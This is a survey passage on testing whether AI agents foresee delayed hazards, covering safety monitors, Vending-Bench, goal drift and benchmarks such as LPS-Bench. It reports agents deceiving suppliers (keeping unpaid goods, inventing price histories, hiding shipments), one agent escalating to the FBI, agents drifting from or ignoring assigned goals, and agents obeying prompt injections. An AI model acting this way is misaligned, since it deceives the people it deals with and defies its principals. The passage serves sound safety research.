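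A false alarm does little harm if the system only replies more gently or gives the number of a crisis line, but other responses are more serious. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review flagged accounts, including the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The company can ban the user, and it notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may also alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. A ban or a report to police or parents should therefore require much stronger evidence than a gentler reply. Staff review gives some protection against false alarms, but it also means that staff read private conversations.

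OpenAI checked for overreaction and found that everyday responses were broadly comparable with and without the summaries, and that users had no meaningful preference between them. This is reassuring about ordinary chats, but it doesn't show how the summaries affect responses to a novelist writing about a murder, or to someone who had one bad night and now wants help with something unrelated.

Mistakes in the notes could also affect later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not say whether users can read or correct them.

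Deleting the notes after a while limits the harm to privacy and the effect of any errors, but it also sets the system's memory horizon. A note that expires after a few weeks will not help the system notice a decline that takes a year. This conflict hardly arises within a single conversation, because the chatbot already has the text and only needs to use it better. Developers can therefore improve how the chatbot uses the current conversation first, and store notes only for dangers serious enough to justify keeping them.

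### Predicting the rest of an agent's run

An agent that uses tools can cause delayed harm even when its user has no bad intent. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sets up graphics software that works only with a certain driver version. Later, for a different task, the agent plans to install a newer version. The update looks harmless on its own, but it would break the earlier setup. A monitor can foresee the failure only if it connects the planned update with the agent's earlier actions.

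JANUS is a method for training such a monitor. Before judging a step, the monitor writes a short prediction of how the rest of the run will go. It then uses this prediction and the record so far to decide whether to stop the agent.

Training gives equal weight to how closely a prediction matches what happened later in the recorded run and how often the monitor reaches the right verdict when it uses the prediction. Removing either reward made the monitor let through far more harm and block many more harmless tasks. With only the first reward, the monitor could write accurate predictions that left out whatever mattered for safety, while the second alone did not tie the prediction to what would really happen.

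The table shows how often harm got past the monitor, averaged over three sets of tests. The last column gives the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in one of those sets.

| Condition | Average failure rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the run visible | 0.280 | 0.639 |
| First half visible | 0.175 | 0.670 |
| First three quarters visible | 0.121 | 0.629 |
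| Whole run visible | 0.072 | 0.680 |
| Whole run, no training in prediction | 0.149 | 0.526 |
| Whole run, no prediction written during use | 0.123 | 0.557 |
| Whole run, true future supplied | 0.052 | 0.680 |

Without any monitor, the average failure rate on these tests was 0.432. The monitor prevented about a third of the failures when it could see only the first quarter of a run, and about five sixths when it could see the whole run. The whole run includes the harmful action itself, so the rows for partial runs are better evidence of foresight. Some hazards gave little early warning. On LPS-Bench, a test of hazards in planning, the monitor did not prevent half the failures when it could see only a quarter of the run.

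Without training in prediction, the failure rate roughly doubled, from 0.072 to 0.149. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks, so greater caution alone doesn't explain the trained monitor's lower failure rate. Replacing the monitor's predictions with the true future would have lowered the failure rate only to 0.052, so its predictions were already fairly good.

The evidence has two main weaknesses. The training runs were simulations in which a language model generated the result of every tool call, so the monitor learned from a model's predictions of how software fails. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the labels, including whether an unfinished run was already unsafe. If GPT-5.5 misses a type of delayed harm, the labels won't train the monitor to detect it. The tests came from other research groups, which makes it less likely that the monitor only learned quirks of its training data. But many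 of the tests involve deliberate attacks, and an attacker's instructions may be easier to spot than an innocent-looking mistake like the driver update.

### Breakdowns with the facts still available

A better memory would not prevent every failure in a long task. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language-model agents ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Most runs used around 25 million tokens. An agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but could keep notes. Every model had runs in which it broke down and stopped selling anything.

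The breakdowns did not begin around the time the context filled up, as they should have if a full context caused them. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context was full, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before that point. In a separate comparison of three memory sizes with GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

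This does not fully rule out forgetting as a cause. Once the context was full, the agent lost old text every day, so a breakdown 51 days later could still have come from a lost detail. The correlation is also based on only nine averages, each from five runs.

The records of individual runs are more convincing. The usual problem began with an email that gave the expected delivery date of an order. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine, but they would not arrive until later in the day. When the attempt failed, the agent looked for a more dramatic explanation instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The agent had the relevant email but drew the wrong conclusion from it and treated that conclusion as fact.

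Current models do much better. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, now uses a harder version that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Agents start with $500. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds September results for GPT-6 Sol ($14,428), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($9,235). There is still plenty of room for improvement, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

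A higher balance shows that an agent can keep a business going for a year, but not that it does so safely. All three models in the September runs deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and made this a written policy, so a lasting record could help its misconduct continue.

### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its assigned goal while the goal is still in its context, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured it over more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in every agent it tested. This happened partly because agents increasingly copied patterns from their own history as it grew longer.

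In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told to maximise profit. Messages from colleagues and news reports pressed them to buy environmentally friendly stocks instead, which always earned less. The researchers scored drift from 0, with all the money in the right stocks, to 1, with all of it in the wrong ones. Over 30 steps, the newer models hardly drifted, while the older GPT-4o mini did.

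The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps and handed its history to newer models. Several models that had resisted all the direct pressure continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of the experiment. In one version, the agents recognised that they should now pursue profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Unclear instructions may have caused some of these failures, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal reliably in the handover test once the prompt said explicitly that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve it.

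Changing the agent's goal caused similar trouble. After 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did.

The correct goal stood at the top of the context throughout these experiments, but the longer record of past behaviour outweighed it, so pinning the goal there would not have helped. Each experiment had only ten runs per model. An inherited history had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room, so the size of the problem probably varies a lot between tasks. Still, a designer who hands a task from one agent to another should be careful about passing on the full transcript. The goal, the standing rules and a list of verified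 facts, such as which valves are open, would give the new agent what it needs without a long example of bad behaviour to copy. Menon and colleagues did not test this handover, and like any summary, the list could leave out a warning sign.

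## Testing whether an agent foresees a hazard

A tank agent may close the bypass valve in time without foreseeing the burst. It may be reacting to a high gauge reading, or it may close valves whenever it can. A good test should rule out both explanations and, if the agent fails, show whether the cause was memory, credit assignment or look-ahead.

### Comparing matched runs

The tester prepares pairs of runs that differ only in the warning sign. In one run the valve stays ajar after step 10, and in the other it is shut. The tester also delays the valve's effect on the pressure, so the agent gets the same readings in both runs until it has to decide whether to go back. If the agent reliably returns to the valve before step 600 in the first run and keeps working in the second, it must have used the warning sign. If it returns in both, it is being cautious whether or not the sign is present.

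This doesn't work for a slow drift, because the readings themselves are the warning. The tester can instead shuffle the earlier readings and leave the latest one in place, which removes the trend. An agent that still raises the alarm is responding to the current pressure rather than to its rise.

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, used matched runs in SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business where a language model buys produce for 90 days. Customers who receive short deliveries order less over the following weeks in one version but not in the other, and the two versions look identical to the agent on the first morning. The agent can protect customers by paying for emergency stock.

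None of the nine models in this comparison extended this protection reliably more between day 14 and day 88 when customers reacted to shortages, the version with delayed harm, than when they did not. Claude Fable 5.1 extended it by 13 percentage points when customers reacted and by 26 points when they did not, so the 13-point rise is not good evidence that it learned from the delayed harm. Two of the nine models had already protected almost everything by day 14, which left little room to detect a difference.

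### Finding the limit at fault

If the agent fails, the tester changes one condition at a time:

1. Repeat the cue just before the decision, for example by telling the agent that the valve is ajar. If it now acts, its memory was the limit.
2. Shorten the harm lag in training. If a newly trained agent avoids the harm, credit assignment was the limit.
3. Ask the agent what will happen and when. If it predicts the burst but leaves the valve open, neither memory nor credit assignment was the limit.
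4. Move the point of no return closer to the harm, for example from step 600 to step 640. If the agent avoids the burst only in the second case, its look-ahead was too short.

An agent can have several limits at once. If it has forgotten that a valve is open and also never learned what an open valve leads to, repeating the cue won't be enough for it to predict the hazard. The tester should therefore keep repeating the cue during the later checks. The tester should also ask for the prediction in a copy of the run, because the question may remind the agent of the danger.

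Shortening the harm lag also gives the harm more weight. At γ = 0.99, cutting the lag from 640 steps to 50 makes the burst count about 380 times as much when the agent leaves the valve ajar. The agent might then improve because of the added weight rather than because training can now trace the burst to the valve. Dividing the penalty by 380 removes this effect. If a language model is too expensive to retrain, the tester can instead state the link between the valve and the burst in the prompt. If that helps, the agent lacked the knowledge or was not applying it.

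| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Acts only when the current reading shows danger | Late reaction | Hide the danger from the current reading |
| Acts the same way in the safe twin | General caution | Measure the cost of needless actions |
| Succeeds only when the tester repeats the cue | Memory horizon too short | Plot avoidance against cue lag |
| Fails with the cue repeated, but succeeds after training with a shorter harm lag | Credit horizon too short | Plot avoidance against harm lag |
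| Predicts the harm and avoids it only when it is near | Safety look-ahead too short | Raise the discount factor or lengthen the safety critic's horizon |
| Predicts the harm but fails even when it is near | Penalty too small, or predictions do not guide actions | Replay the run with the correct action |
| Succeeded earlier in training but fails now | Lost lesson | Test saved copies of the agent |
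| Chooses the right action too late | Slow detection or slow response | Measure the warning time |

### What these checks have found

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested the effect of repeating the cue. In each of the benchmark's 103 scenarios, a user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, talks about other things, and then asks it to resume the task. They ran each scenario with a short and a long history, and with and without a reminder of the rule at the end. The table shows how often agents finished the task but broke the rule.

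| Model | Short, reminder | Short, no reminder | Long, reminder | Long, no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For the first three models, a long history did little harm if the rule came at the end, so their problem was memory, as this test defines it. Llama-3.1-8B often broke the rule even with a reminder, so it must have had another problem. The long histories had only about 6,000 tokens, so the rule was still in the context window when it lost its influence, as in the earlier experiments with uncompacted histories.

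Shen and colleagues also count the matched pairs in which a model was safe with the reminder and unsafe without it. For GPT-5.5, these made up 11.5% of pairs. Chance variation between runs produces some pairs like this, so a tester should also count the pairs in which the model was unsafe with the reminder and safe without it.

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) compared what agents said with what they did. Each agent managed stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks, while hidden problems such as port congestion started and ended. The agent had to give a reason for every order, and another language model recorded which problems it mentioned. The four models tested named 84–88% of the problems, usually in the week each problem began.

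Their results differed much more. Deb and Krishnan set the scale so that 0 is the score of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs, and 1 is the average score of a program that computes an exact belief state from the same observations the agent gets. GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.49. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed problems slightly sooner but scored −0.13 and −0.23. The program has one advantage over the agents because it uses the true probabilities of each problem, while they get only a description in words.

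The models also failed in different ways. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised that a port was congested but counted 104 units in transit, many of them delayed by the congestion, as stock it could rely on. It then had nothing to sell for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when it was selling about 20 a week and already had 117 on the way. A test that records only whether the agent responded would count this order as a success.

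The first case also shows why the tester should ask about consequences. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified the congestion but may not have worked out that the goods would arrive too late. If so, it failed to predict the harm, and its correct answer about the congestion made its understanding look better than it was.

In SMB Bench, agents rarely identified why orders were falling. Bansal and colleagues examined 323 runs in which customers reacted to short deliveries. Agents wrote down the link between the shortages and the falling orders in 69 of those runs, and they also protected every customer within three days in only 12 of the 69. Written notes are an incomplete record of why a model acts, so some agents may have understood more than they wrote.

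They also replayed runs in which an agent wrote in its notes after a shortage that it needed more stock, but didn't order it. This time they placed the orders, and profit rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. A replay like this shows that the missed action would still have helped, which a tester needs to know before blaming the agent for not taking it.

### Plotting avoidance against the two lags

Unlike a single pass or fail, two performance curves show how close an agent is to its limits, provided each varies one lag and holds the other constant, as in the two T-Mazes.

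To measure the cue-lag curve, the tester shows the agent which of two valves is ajar, waits a varying number of steps, and then gives it time to close only one. The burst always comes 50 steps after the decision. Because the agent can't close both valves, general caution doesn't help it.

For the harm-lag curve, the agent chooses between two equally convenient ways of doing a job, one of which leaves a valve ajar. The valve then locks, so the agent can't correct the mistake later and doesn't need to remember it. The burst comes after a delay that the tester varies. The tester trains new agents for each delay and adjusts the penalty to cancel the effect of discounting.

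The numbers below are invented to show how to read the curves. Guessing avoids the burst half the time in both tasks.

| Lag in steps | Bursts avoided, varying the cue lag | Bursts avoided, varying the harm lag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 97% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% |
| 200 | 97% | 58% |
| 400 | 96% | 51% |
| 600 | 53% | 50% |

This agent's memory fails at a lag somewhere between 400 and 600 steps, and its credit assignment fails between 100 and 200. The original tank has a cue lag of up to 590 steps and a harm lag of 640, so the agent can't handle either. A longer memory alone would probably not help, so the designer should first fix credit assignment, for example with the immediate penalty described earlier, and then extend the memory.

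The 58% could mean that every trained agent does slightly better than guessing, or that about two in ten learned the link and the rest learned nothing. The tester should therefore report each trained agent's result separately. Zhang calls for a shared benchmark for credit assignment with similar safeguards. The benchmark would branch runs from saved states, continue each branch several times, and report how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

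### Warning time and false alarms

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. The *warning time* is the number of steps from the first alarm to the point of no return. If the tank agent raises the alarm at step 590, it has 10 steps left, which is too few if closing the valve takes 15. The tester should report how often the warning came too late or never came, because the average warning time can be long enough even if one warning in twenty comes too late.

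An agent can also respond too late because it spends too long thinking. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (2026) describes a test for agents that operate a computer screen. A prompt appears briefly, and the tester can set the time allowed for a response anywhere from 250 to 2,000 milliseconds. A simulator that pauses while the model thinks would not reveal that a response was too late.

An agent can get long warning times by raising the alarm constantly, so the tester also has to measure false alarms on the safe twins at the same settings. Even if each step has only an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of safe 600-step runs will contain at least one. If alarms come just as early in the safe twins as in the dangerous runs, the long warning time doesn't show foresight.

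Some test cases should be deliberately ambiguous. In STOCKTAKE, the number of ships passing through a canal falls identically in the first week of a real closure and in a false alarm. No agent can distinguish the two from that reading alone, so a good response does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) also treats safety as a balance between acting and refusing, and tests whether agents choose appropriately as the history, their permissions and the state of the environment change.

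### How many runs are enough

If an agent fails in 1% of dangerous situations, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent runs is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So 300 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n runs without a failure put the rate below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one run fails, the tester needs about 473 runs in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

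Each of these runs must contain the hazard. If the valve is ajar in one ordinary run out of 1,000, 300 ordinary runs will probably not test whether the agent foresees the hazard.

Repeating a scenario also provides less information than running a new one. GPT-5.5 broke no rules when Shen and colleagues ran it five times on each of 103 scenarios, with a safeguard that restored old rules and checked each action. If all 515 runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.6%. If repetitions of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 103 independent results, and the limit would be 2.9%.

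A failure rate below 1% may still be too high if the agent is used for a long time. Shen and colleagues prove that if the risk of failure is at least ε on every dangerous occasion, the chance of at least one failure in n occasions is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that chance is at least 63% over 100 occasions.

Comparing two agents takes many runs too. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to act on delayed consequences, and the share of runs with losses over $10,000 fell from 25% (three of 12) to 8% (one of 12). If training had no effect, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about 30% of the time. The agent also withdrew protection from customers less often, with the rate falling from 5.8 to 1.0 times per run, which is more convincing evidence that training changed its behaviour.

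### What existing benchmarks demand

Chen and colleagues noted in *The Horizon Gap* that a task can be long without requiring a long memory. To check whether a benchmark requires memory, the tester can run an agent that sees only the current observation. If this agent avoids as many harms as an agent with a memory, the current observation already reveals the hazards.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of six tasks based on the video game Doom, probably demands little long-term memory. It penalizes the agent for carrying too much, picking up poison, hitting bystanders with a rocket, standing on lava, falling too far or injuring someone with an exploding barrel. Episodes last 2,100 steps, or one minute. The agent can still benefit from remembering what lies behind it, because it has a 90-degree view, and on harder levels obstacles hide some of the objects.

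Most of the dangers are visible when the agent has to choose, and an on-screen display lists the weapons it carries. The harm comes immediately or after a short delay, such as the flight time of a rocket. Tomilin and colleagues describe the skill involved as short-term prediction.

Two of their experiments suggest that much of the difficulty is in interpreting the current image. Colouring each type of object differently raised the reward by 21% in the carrying task, with similar costs. Adding the distance to each point in the image raised the reward by 34% in the falling task, though that agent was trained without regard to costs. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, also assigns a cost when the violation happens, such as when a robot hits an obstacle or exceeds a speed limit.

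#### LPS-Bench

*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents plan safely in long tasks with many tools. Language models wrote the instructions, simulated tools and safety criteria, and human experts reviewed each case. The 570 cases cover 65 scenarios in seven areas, including web browsing, files and office work. Some involve honest users whose requests are vague or badly ordered, and others involve users who try to manipulate the agent.

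A run counts as safe only if every step meets the criterion, which depends on the user. With an honest user, the agent may finish the task with suitable precautions or stop to ask. With a manipulative user, it must refuse or stop before doing harm. The scores leave out runs that broke down for technical reasons before any violation. DeepSeek-R1 judged the runs. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 210 runs, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them on 202 of those.

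The table shows the percentage of safe runs for all 13 models and for the two that did best against manipulative users.

| Risk | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing subtasks in a harmful order | 28.7 | 61.8 | 56.4 |
| Following instructions too literally | 38.0 | 71.0 | 27.4 |
| Making false assumptions about vague details | 7.4 | 5.9 | 26.5 |
| Planning wastefully | 40.9 | 95.5 | 89.6 |
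| Completing a harmful goal split into harmless-looking parts | 33.8 | 98.5 | 77.9 |
| Believing a false account of earlier actions | 29.8 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Obeying instructions hidden in files or other surroundings | 27.3 | 93.9 | 69.2 |
| Acting on outdated information | 31.4 | 100.0 | 86.5 |
| Giving in to prompt injection or a jailbreak | 38.6 | 94.0 | 98.5 |

The best models resisted most manipulation but often guessed when an honest request was unclear. In one case, a user asked an agent to book theatre tickets for the "product leads" with "the card we used last time". The tools listed three cards and three groups with similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked a group and a card and spent $2,400, while Gemini 3 Pro stopped to ask.

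In this example the agent needed little memory, because the tools had just returned the conflicting options and the harm came as soon as it paid. In other cases the agent must look further ahead to put subtasks in a safe order, or can look back at the record to check a false account of its earlier actions. But runs stop at 100 steps, and the benchmark doesn't vary how long ago the warning appeared or how late the harm arrives. A low score therefore shows that an agent plans unsafely, but not which of its horizons is too short.

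Chen and colleagues also tried adding safety advice to the prompts, which gave limited and inconsistent improvements. To check whether the advice made models too cautious, they gave four open models 56 harmless tasks. Adding the advice changed completion rates by −8.9 to +3.6 percentage points.

The exact scores should be treated with some caution. In a further experiment, the researchers reran ten of the original cases for each of four risks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe in 20% of the prompt-injection cases, compared with 94% in the main test, and in 60% of the false-assumption cases, compared with 6%. These small samples may not be representative of the full set, and the researchers could not verify the exact versions of some models they used. All the models in the main test are also older than today's best.

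#### Tests that come closer

Shen and colleagues' benchmark requires memory because the resumed request doesn't state the rule unless the reminder is included. Its two history lengths give two points on a cue-lag curve, and adding more lengths would be simple. *ATBench* (2026) includes two-part runs in which a risk in the second part depends on something the agent learned or received permission to do in the first. Safe and unsafe versions share the same earlier history, so the history alone doesn't reveal the right label.

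The harm lag is harder to find in existing tests. SMB Bench comes closest, since it switches a delayed harm on and off, but it doesn't vary the length of the delay. Its agents can also look up past sales and deliveries in a database, so they need to remember less. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) offers agents a small reward now or a larger one after 20 steps, so the delay is fixed and the outcome is always a reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) varies a delay, with maximums of 5, 10 and 20 steps, but it delays the agent's information about the state, not the harm.

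A tester who needs a harm-lag curve will therefore probably have to build the task. SMB Bench would be a reasonable starting point, because it can already restore a run to any morning and continue from there. The tester would need to make customers react after one, two, four or eight weeks, and keep the total loss the same for every delay.
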